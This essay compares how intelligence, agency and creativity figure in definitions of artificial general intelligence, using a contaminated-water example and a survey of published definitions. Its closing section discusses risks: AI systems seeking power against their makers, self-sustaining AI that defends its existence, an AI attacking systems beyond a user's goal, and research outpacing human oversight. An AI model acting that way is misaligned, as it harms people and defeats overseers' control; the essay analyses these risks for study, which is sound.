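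Even that comparison is debatable. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that young children are flexible, fast learners who make many new connections, but not great long-term planners. The adult is more intelligent by the working definition, but the child may be more intelligent by Chollet's, which would put her in the same row as the scientist. Either way, she will learn to plan better, so the combination lasts only a few years. Patrick, who made hats from shells while losing his words to dementia, might be an adult example, though a doubtful one.

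*Extended Creativity* (2025) suggests another reason to doubt the child's place in the table. It treats creative agency as a relationship that depends on whether other people see an entity's actions as significant. On this view, the child would lack creative agency if nobody paid attention to the pirates. This seems to confuse having agency with getting noticed, although it is a reasonable account of how someone influences an art or a science.

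### All three

The physician John Snow had intelligence, agency and creativity. In 1854 cholera killed hundreds of people in Soho, London, within a few weeks. Most doctors blamed bad air, but Snow suspected the water. He found that the deaths clustered around a pump in Broad Street, and persuaded local officials to remove its handle. The investigation took intelligence, his theory was creative because it was new and valuable, and he showed agency by pursuing it on his own initiative.

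Few scientists have a month like that. Most spend much of their time repeating measurements, applying for money and using other people's methods. Someone who visited in an ordinary week might classify a scientist as an agent that follows standard procedures, so creativity is the easiest of the three attributes to miss.

### A contaminant in the water

The differences are easier to see if all eight face the same problem. Suppose an unknown chemical sometimes appears in a town's tap water, in some houses, early in the morning, and is gone by noon. The reservoir, the treatment works and the local factory all test clean. The cause is a new lining in some of the pipes, which releases a harmless compound. When water stands in the pipes overnight, chlorine turns the compound into the contaminant through a reaction that nobody has described.

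| | What it does | What it fails to do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Works out the average concentration | Everything else | Someone to choose the sum and enter the figures |
| Oracle | Infers from the sampling times that the chemical forms in standing water, and recommends running the taps each morning | Identify the reaction, or ask for another sample | Someone to collect samples and ask questions |
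| Bacterium | Swims towards the chemical, if the chemical happens to attract it | Recognise that the town has a problem | Someone to do the whole investigation |
| Natural selection | May eventually produce bacteria that digest the chemical | Aim at clean water, or work to a deadline | Bacteria that benefit from digesting it, and an engineer to put them to use |
| Procedure-following agent | Tests every street at every hour, then replaces suspect parts until the chemical disappears | Explain what happened | Someone to propose a new explanation |
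| Model that invents when asked | Suggests the reaction and an experiment to confirm it | Notice the problem or carry out the experiment | Someone to ask a good question and test the answer |
| Child | Fills jars from the tap all day, adds soap, and sees that the first jar makes strange bubbles | Understand why the bubbles matter, or stay interested | An adult to recognise the clue and stop her from drinking the water |
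| Scientist | Notices the pattern, explains it and designs a safer lining | Replace the town's pipes alone | A laboratory, access to the pipes and someone to pay |

The procedure-following agent might get rid of the contaminant without any new ideas. Suppose there are 30 suspect parts, and replacing and testing each one takes a week. The agent would reach the right one after 15 or 16 weeks on average. A scientist who thought of the reaction could leave a piece of the lining in a jar of chlorinated water and have good evidence the next morning. Creativity saves months here, but the town doesn't strictly need it. It matters more afterwards, because only someone who knows the reaction can warn other towns that use a similar lining.

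The model that invents when asked depends heavily on the question. It may give the mayor a careful list of factories if she asks which one is polluting the water, but it is much more likely to suggest the pipes if she asks what could make a chemical appear only overnight. Even then, we could easily overestimate the model, because its explanation joins two familiar things, a pipe lining and chlorine, which Boden calls combinational creativity.

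Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that language models are capable of transformational creativity. They distinguish looking between known examples, looking beyond them, and changing the dimensions that define them, and they think current models are limited to the first two. They also say models can prove new theorems from established premises but cannot formulate original premises from experience. Their paper came out before the autumn's results in mathematics, but many of those results are proofs, which don't directly contradict this view. A contaminant that required a new kind of chemistry would be a harder test than the pipe lining.

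Without a scientist, the town could try to get the three attributes by combining other systems. Six pairs have all three between them. The procedure-following agent and the model that invents when asked would probably work well together, because the agent could gather the data, ask the model for explanations, and test each one. The bacterium and the same model also have all three attributes, but the bacterium cannot ask a question or carry out an experiment, so its agency doesn't help.

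Systems can therefore combine their attributes only if each can use what the others produce. It is also unclear whether to classify the agent and the model separately or as one system. If an engineer writes software that passes messages between them, the combined system may belong in the same category as the scientist, even though neither component has changed.

### Beyond high and low

Rating each attribute as either "high" or "low" gives a convenient eight combinations, but it hides a lot of variation. Three levels of each attribute would give 27 combinations, and ten would give 1,000. Moving the line between high and low also changes which row an example belongs in. The three-year-old has low intelligence compared with an adult and very high intelligence compared with a salmon.

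A person's attributes also vary between areas of life. A chemist may be highly inventive in the laboratory and cook the same three dinners every week. She may run a large research project without supervision and still need her husband to remind her to see a dentist. An overall rating of her creativity or agency would average out these differences, so it isn't much use for predicting how she will act in a particular area.

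Each attribute also has parts. *Extended Creativity* describes three levels of agency proposed by the sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer. Causal agency is the capacity to have effects, contingent agency is the ability to respond to context and choose among alternatives, and intentional agency is acting with purpose or reflection. A flood has only causal agency, so it would not count as an agent on the working definition. A driverless taxi has contingent agency, since it can choose another route when a road is closed.

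Rosenbloom similarly distinguishes three levels of intelligence. Immediate intelligence is choosing well in the present. Cumulative intelligence adds learning throughout life. Full-spectrum intelligence adds much of what we find in people, including self-awareness, feelings, language and working with others. He considers most machine learning only an approximation of lifelong learning, because the system finishes training before it starts work. A model with fixed weights and an apprentice might give equally good advice about the pipes today, but the apprentice will probably give better advice next year.

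### Can we rank intelligences at all?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more basic objection to "high intelligence". They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that no single scale can rank intelligences without arbitrary choices. Anyone building a scale has to divide abilities into types and decide how much each type matters. A system that scores 3.56 on one reasonable scale will get a very different score on another that is about equally reasonable.

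Suppose testers score an AI model and a person out of ten on three kinds of task, and two groups of researchers weight the tasks differently.

| Task | Weight on scale X | Weight on scale Y | AI model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50% | 20% | 10 | 3 |
| Conversation | 30% | 30% | 8 | 7 |
| Handling objects | 20% | 50% | 1 | 9 |

The model scores 7.6 on scale X and the person scores 5.4, but on scale Y the person scores 7.2 and the model 4.9. More accurate testing would not settle which is more intelligent, because the groups already agree on all the scores.

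Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. No human would make that mistake, but they argue that it doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. They also warn against treating a machine's high IQ test score as evidence of broad ability.

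The argument doesn't rule out every ranking. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher on every scale that gives all the tasks some weight. When abilities are strongly correlated within a group, most scales also rank its members similarly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that IQ tests may work partly for this reason in people. Among AI models, benchmark scores are correlated strongly enough for a single scale to be useful, though it leaves out a lot. There is no reason to expect the same correlations across people, salmon and language models.

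The choice of scale affects some of the eight examples more than others. The oracle solves so many more kinds of problem than the bacterium that almost any sensible scale would rank it higher. The child's rank is much less certain, because a scale that gives enough weight to flexible learning could put her above an adult. Natural selection's rank is similarly uncertain, because it could be high on a scale based on the range of its solutions but low on one based on speed.

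### What three axes leave out

A more ambitious approach is to map every kind of mind there could be. The philosopher Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984, and Shanahan (2018) takes up the phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds*. The space includes the animal minds that have evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI system people might build. Yampolskiy (2014) treats minds as software in *The Universe of Minds* and proves that there are infinitely many of them. If so, at least one of the eight rows contains infinitely many minds.

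In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman urges researchers to study many kinds of minds, not just those of adult humans, together with their "niches", the sets of requirements that different minds meet. The town's contaminated water is one niche. If the problem were instead that nobody trusted the water company, the most useful person might be a good listener, and the three axes don't measure how well someone listens.

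Other maps do include social abilities. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (2017) has three axes, including social complexity and computational complexity. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) uses three maps, because the differences that matter among cells are not the ones that matter among animals or among partnerships of people and AI. Its map of animals and machines has axes for agency, computational complexity and interaction between agents. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low, with a large gap between them and living things.

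The gap depends partly on how Solé and colleagues define agency. They define it as the capacity to regulate one's dealings with the environment so as to keep oneself going, and propose to measure it by how strongly a system's continued existence depends on its own choices. To simplify, suppose a bacterium has a 90% chance of surviving the day if it swims normally and a 20% chance if it swims at random. Its survival depends heavily on its choices, so its agency is high. A program that books flights will still exist tomorrow even if it books the wrong flight, so its agency is close to zero.

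By the same measure, a rich heir whose staff would keep her alive whatever she did has little agency, even if she spends her days founding charities. Much of what this measures seems to be vulnerability. Under the working definition, the heir has plenty of agency and the booking program has some, so the gap on the map would be narrower.

Solé and colleagues note that a region may be empty because physics forbids it, because anything there would be unstable, or because neither evolution nor engineers have tried it. The same caution applies to the rows for creativity alone and for agency and creativity. Examples are scarce and arguable, but that may be because engineers have had little reason to build a system that has plenty of initiative and original ideas and is bad at solving problems.

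Any map also requires deciding where one system ends and another begins. Solé and colleagues describe a slime mould that finds efficient routes through a maze to food. The mould spreads and reinforces the channels that carry the most flow, while the walls, which an experimenter designed, limit where it can go. Solé and colleagues regard the mould and the maze as solving the problem together. A bacterium in the town's pipes raises a similar difficulty, because the individual is an example of agency, while its population, over thousands of generations, is an example of natural selection.

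Shanahan asks how consciousness is distributed through the space of possible minds. We can't answer that from scores for intelligence, agency and creativity, which also leave out what a mind wants. Suppose the company that makes the pipe lining employs a scientist who is as intelligent, determined and inventive as the one working for the town. If she finds the same reaction and then uses her abilities to make sure nobody else finds it, she still occupies the same point on the map as the town's scientist.

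## Do definitions of AGI conflate the three?

The best-known definitions of artificial general intelligence mostly don't conflate intelligence, agency and creativity. They either require several of these attributes on purpose or focus on intelligence and leave the others open. People tend to conflate them later, when they use evidence of one attribute to claim that a system meets a definition requiring another.

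### Conflating and bundling

Conflating two attributes means mistaking them for one, whereas bundling them means requiring both while knowing that they differ. A driving test bundles eyesight, knowledge of the rules and control of the car, which nobody thinks are the same thing. An examiner who excused a learner from the practical test because she got full marks in theory would be conflating knowledge of the rules with control of the car.

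In definitions of AGI, the word "autonomous" can often hide this kind of mistake. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives two different meanings. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended use without outside intervention. Under the paper's own definition, it can carry out long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing supervision. A driverless taxi meets the second definition but not the first.

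A definition of AGI that combines several properties is clearer when it lists them. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets explicit, though debatable, numerical thresholds for autonomy, generality and several other properties. The lowest level, for fixed automation, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while the next level, for agents built on language models, requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks. This ordering makes sense if autonomy is separate from agency, since a script that copies invoices all night works without help but makes no choices.

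### OpenAI's Charter and its five levels

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two requirements: breadth across kinds of work, and enough autonomy to work without a person directing every action. In practice the second requirement includes agency, because most paid work involves choosing what to do next. The Charter definition doesn't mention creativity. If people do most valuable work by known methods, a system could qualify without having an original idea.

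*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, whose author did all the scoring alone, rates definitions on how clearly they state whether AGI must set its own goals. It gives OpenAI's Charter a middle rating, which seems reasonable because the Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" doesn't settle whether the system chooses its goals or only the means. OpenAI apparently intends the second reading, since its *Built for broad benefit* describes deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) instead reserves "general" for systems that form their own goals. By that standard, an AI that ran every company in the world on its owners' instructions would not be general.

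OpenAI still had the 2018 wording in its Charter in the summer of 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had published a new statement, *Our principles* (2026), in April. Its contracts have changed more. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could earn $100 billion in profit, and an amendment in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments independent of technological progress. The profit test had little to do with intelligence, agency or creativity. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

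When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026). Tech Trenches objects that the headline scores came from closed problems with answer keys, and that OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Anyone who inferred from Astra's maths score that it met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter would be conflating intelligence with agency.

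But OpenAI also published results on acting. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work that takes several steps. These results are a better kind of evidence, though neither score shows that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Brockman gave the claim as his own opinion. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

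OpenAI also has a scale of progress, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The scale separates the three attributes more clearly than the Charter does, since reasoners have intelligence, agents add agency, and innovators add creativity. But it also puts them in a fixed order, so it covers only four of the eight combinations: none of the attributes, intelligence alone, intelligence with agency, and all three. It leaves out a model that derives a new formula only when a physicist asks, which would have reached the fourth level without passing the third.

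That does little harm if the levels are a forecast of what OpenAI will build next. But people who use them to classify existing systems will tend to assume that anything inventive must also have initiative.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe the performance levels in "Levels of AGI", a framework that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The framework rates narrow systems separately, and it classes the Go program AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso system.

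A separate scale for autonomy runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but doesn't determine which one people choose. A hospital could have a system that diagnoses as well as its best doctors and still only let it advise them. So the proposal separates intelligence from autonomy. It separates autonomy from agency less clearly, because it calls its most autonomous level "AI as an Agent", even though the script that copies invoices runs unsupervised and isn't much of an agent.

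The DeepMind researchers include creativity among the abilities that a test of AGI should cover. But a system only has to do well on most tasks, so it could do poorly on the creative ones and still pass. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and propose five degrees of it instead.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the "Competent" level, which they describe as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. That level is actually set by the median adult who has the relevant skill, which is a slightly different threshold. The median adult can't translate a contract from Japanese, whereas the median adult with that skill does it fairly well.

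They also take inspiration from Legg and Hutter's formula, which scores agents by the reward they collect. Taken literally, the formula would exclude any system that isn't an agent. But Genewein and colleagues say they don't use it literally, and they accept that an oracle could be an AGI. Their definition therefore permits AGI without agency, although the formula that inspired it applies only to agents. This is probably the easiest place in the research literature to conflate intelligence and agency by accident.

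### Learning efficiency and the ten abilities

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill requires neither agency nor creativity, but the tests that grew out of it have become more demanding. In ARC-AGI-3, made by ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, players have to discover for themselves what each game is about, which takes some agency. ARC Prize did not treat even GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score as proof of AGI because, as Business Standard explains, the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

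Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that is based on a century of factor analysis. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
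| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Agency appears mainly as planning, one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. The test requires devising a sequence of actions for a given goal, but not choosing the goal or carrying out the plan. Mr. M, who could reason but hardly ever started anything, might have passed it. Creativity appears mostly as fluency, which is part of memory retrieval. Fluency includes quickly thinking of several solutions to a practical problem, much like naming uses for a shoe. It is defined by speed and ease, not by whether anyone has had the idea before.

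Strictly, the definition requires both planning and producing ideas, since a system that couldn't do them would score below 100%. But it could still score at least 80%, because these skills belong to two abilities worth 10% each. The total that people quote as a measure of progress therefore depends little on either skill.

Memory affects the score much more. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a system that can't store them will struggle to pursue a goal for weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that using very long prompts to make up for this is a "contortion" that hides the weakness. They are right about the model's own abilities, though a customer who buys a model and a harness together still gets some of the benefit of memory.

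The only revision to the scores lowered GPT-5's from 58%, in AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*, to 57% in the current paper. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figures don't cover newer models.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by some of the paper's co-authors, doesn't claim that their definition captures exactly what others in the field mean by AGI. They wanted a definition precise enough for people to compare forecasts. A forum post, *A bad definition of AGI*, says GPT-5 lacks something that most people have, and compares the model to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the cut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. The post says the missing quality is hard to name. The hairdresser seems to lack tact, which is different from intelligence, agency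 and creativity.

### Invention as the test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested harder tests. One is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Another is whether a model could invent a game as good as Go, not just play Go well.

Both tests require intelligence and creativity. Whether the first also requires agency depends on how the tester runs it. If she asks for a theory of gravity that fits with special relativity, she has supplied the problem, so a model that invents only when asked could pass. If she gives the model a library but no task, it also has to choose to work on gravity.

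Nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail the relativity test. One defence of the test is that the human brain is our only example of general intelligence, so a machine that can't do what the best brains have done is arguably missing something. But a nurse who would never have discovered relativity is generally intelligent too, so the test is more useful for judging how far machines can go than for judging when they reach a human level.

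The physicist David Deutsch goes further and makes creativity the core of general intelligence. In a 2012 essay, *Creative Blocks*, he argues that an AGI must be able to create new explanations, and that nobody can specify this ability by listing the right outputs. A programmer can specify a temperature converter by giving the Fahrenheit figure for each Celsius one, but she can't specify a program that explains dark matter this way, because she would already need the explanation to list it. Deutsch concludes that we need a theory of how minds create explanations before we can build an AGI.

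The argument shows that we can't write out the answers in advance, but we may still be able to recognise a good one. Nobody had a list of acceptable proofs for the open Erdős problems, yet software could check each proof once a model had written it. Similarly, a new explanation of dark matter might predict something that astronomers could look for.

Deutsch deliberately equates intelligence with creativity, because he has a theory on which they belong together. He would presumably say that an oracle using textbook methods relies on the creativity of the people who wrote the textbooks. The weak correlation between IQ and creativity scores is only weak evidence against him, because he thinks that practically everyone can create explanations, whatever they score. He has also argued that an AGI must be free to reject the goals its makers give it, so his conception of AGI includes a strong form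 of agency.

### Aguirre's intersection

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, suggests a different combination, reading AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence together. AlphaFold is strong mainly in intelligence. A driverless car combines autonomy with skill at one kind of task, and a chatbot combines generality with intelligence. Aguirre thinks people can control systems like these fairly easily, and that systems strong in all three are the dangerous ones because they can replace people instead of helping them.

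The chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as AI that can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, which no single person can do.

His policy follows from the intersection. Governments would regulate AI systems partly according to how many of the three properties they have in a strong form:

| Strong in | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
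| None | No special rules |
| One | Rules that depend on the use |
| Two | Registration and independent safety audits |
| All three | Approval before training, and a strong case that the system is safe |

Aguirre would also ban systems that exceed a cap on computing power, set at 10²⁷ operations for training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use, until countries agreed to lift it. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Companies could still build powerful tools, as long as they lacked at least one of the three properties.

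Creativity isn't one of the definition's three properties. An oracle that knows only established methods and a model that invents new ones on request are both strong in generality and intelligence, so both would need registration and audits. But the inventive model may be more dangerous. If a criminal asked how to break into a bank's computers, the oracle would give methods that the bank's engineers could have read about, while the inventive model might find one that nobody had thought to guard against.

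Aguirre could answer that he counts inventiveness as part of intelligence, so his account includes creativity without naming it. His chapter says that full AGI could do original research, and gives creative problem-solving as an example of something that AI was still worse at than people. But the omission could matter in practice, because a regulator who measured intelligence by exam questions would still put the two systems in the same category.

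### What each definition requires

In the table below, "requires" means that a system without the attribute fails the definition. "Permits" means that the definition is meant to cover systems with or without the attribute, and "ignores" means that the definition doesn't mention it.

| Definition | Intelligence | Agency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Requires | Requires in practice, through autonomy | Ignores |
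| OpenAI's reported levels | Requires from level 2 | Requires from level 3 | Requires from level 4 |
| Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Requires | Permits, and rates autonomy separately | Counts as one ability among many |
| Chollet | Requires, as learning efficiency | Ignores | Ignores |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Requires | Requires only planning | Requires only fluency |
| Genewein and colleagues | Requires | Permits | Ignores |
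| Hassabis's tests | Requires | Permits | Requires |
| Deutsch | Requires | Requires freedom to reject goals | Requires, as the core |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Requires | Requires, through autonomy | Requires without naming it |

Every definition requires intelligence of some kind, so the disagreement is mostly about agency and creativity. An older disagreement, about whether AGI must be able to do physical tasks, has faded. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI once meant a machine that could also make coffee or fix a car. As robotics fell behind, most people in the field narrowed the term to work done at a computer.

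### Three systems and four verdicts

The differences are easiest to see with three of the eight combinations: an oracle that answers any question using known methods, a routine agent that can do most office jobs for months by following standard procedures, and an inventor that works only when asked. For a fair comparison, all three have excellent memory, sight and hearing.

| Definition | Oracle | Routine agent | Inventor |
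|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deutsch | No | No | Possibly |
| Aguirre's full AGI | No | No | No |

The oracle fails the Charter definition, however good its answers are, because somebody has to keep asking it questions. The routine agent passes if most valuable work doesn't need new ideas.

All three meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, although the oracle barely does. The definition includes on-the-spot reasoning, which involves problems that nobody can solve by learned habits alone, so the oracle qualifies only if its "known methods" include ordinary deduction and induction.

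Deutsch would reject the oracle and the routine agent because they aren't creative. The inventor creates explanations, but Deutsch would also want to know whether it could refuse a request. It might be able to, since a system that waits to be asked doesn't necessarily have to obey. Aguirre's definition excludes the inventor because it isn't autonomous and the routine agent because it can't do original research.

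The routine agent would be an AGI under two of the four definitions. Further testing would not settle whether it is one, because everyone in this example already agrees on what the systems can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reaches a similar result for the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that only definitions based on task performance supported the claim.

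### Why bundle at all?

It might seem better to drop the term AGI and report intelligence, agency and creativity separately. The best argument for keeping them together is that what matters to society is what a system does, which often depends on how the three combine.

An insurance office shows how much the combination can add. Suppose an employee spends 40 minutes deciding each claim and 20 minutes chasing documents and sending the payment, so she settles one claim an hour. Five claims in every hundred need a new approach, and these take her the full hour whatever software she has. Software that only chases documents and sends payments raises her output to about 1.5 claims an hour. An oracle that only makes the decisions raises it to about 2.7. A routine agent that does both leaves her only the unusual claims, so the office settles 20 claims for every hour she works. That is about five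 times what multiplying the two separate gains would give, because most claims no longer take any of her time.

Economic tests of AGI are meant to measure this kind of effect. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes two. Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn that into $1 million over several months. An AI would need intelligence, plenty of agency and probably some creativity to pass the second test, but the test doesn't specify the proportions.

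Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that any definition of AGI involves a judgement about what is valuable. OpenAI, for example, counts only "economically valuable work" and so treats other work as less important. Choosing which of intelligence, agency and creativity to require also involves such a judgement. An employer who wants to automate an office cares whether a system has agency, while a patient who needs a diagnosis may care only whether the diagnosis is right.

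A bundled definition of AGI sets a yes-or-no threshold, so it doesn't distinguish between systems that fall short. The oracle in the insurance office nearly triples output, yet it doesn't meet the Charter definition. Such a definition is useful for asking when machines could do whole jobs without people, but much less useful as an early warning.

### Which arguments about risk need agency?

People often discuss the risks of AGI as though they all came from the same kind of system. They depend on different attributes.

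| Concern | Agency in the AI | Creativity in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| An AI seeks power against its makers' wishes | Needed | Helpful |
| A person uses AI to make a biological weapon | Not needed | Needed only for a new one |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | Helpful | Helpful |
| AI replaces most workers | Needed for most jobs | Needed for some |
| People act on bad or self-fulfilling answers | Not needed | Not needed |
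| AI research speeds up until nobody can oversee it | Needed only to remove people entirely | Needed |

The argument about power-seeking depends most heavily on agency. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system that plans ahead might try to get them whatever its final goal is. An oracle with no goals of its own has no use for them. A Scientist AI, which would answer questions without pursuing goals, is therefore a sensible response to this concern.

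Removing an AI system's goals is a poor response to misuse, because the user supplies the agency. Someone who wants to start an epidemic already has a goal and can order equipment. They lack knowledge, which a system that only answers questions could provide. Training the system to refuse dangerous questions would help.

Hendrycks and colleagues define several of these dangers separately from AGI. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens, "cyberwarfare AI" can carry out sophisticated attacks on infrastructure, and "self-sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say these systems could arrive before or after AGI, so a government that waited for AGI before acting could be too late to prevent a pandemic. Self-sustaining AI might need a lot of agency but much less general knowledge than a well-educated adult has.

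Cyberattacks can involve intelligence, agency and creativity. According to Business Standard, OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra able to find unknown vulnerabilities in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely by itself. In testing, it found and used two previously unknown flaws in part of Google's browser. OpenAI restricts the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. This addresses misuse by controlling who gives Astra its goals, but it offers much less protection if Astra pursues a vetted user's harmless goal by attacking something it shouldn't.

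The last row of the table is "recursive AI", which Hendrycks and colleagues use for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. This requires agency as well as creativity, but a little agency may be enough for people to lose track of the research much earlier. Suppose an inventor that works only when asked produced a hundred good ideas a day, and its owners had a routine agent build and test each one. The staff might then do nothing except type the same request every morning.
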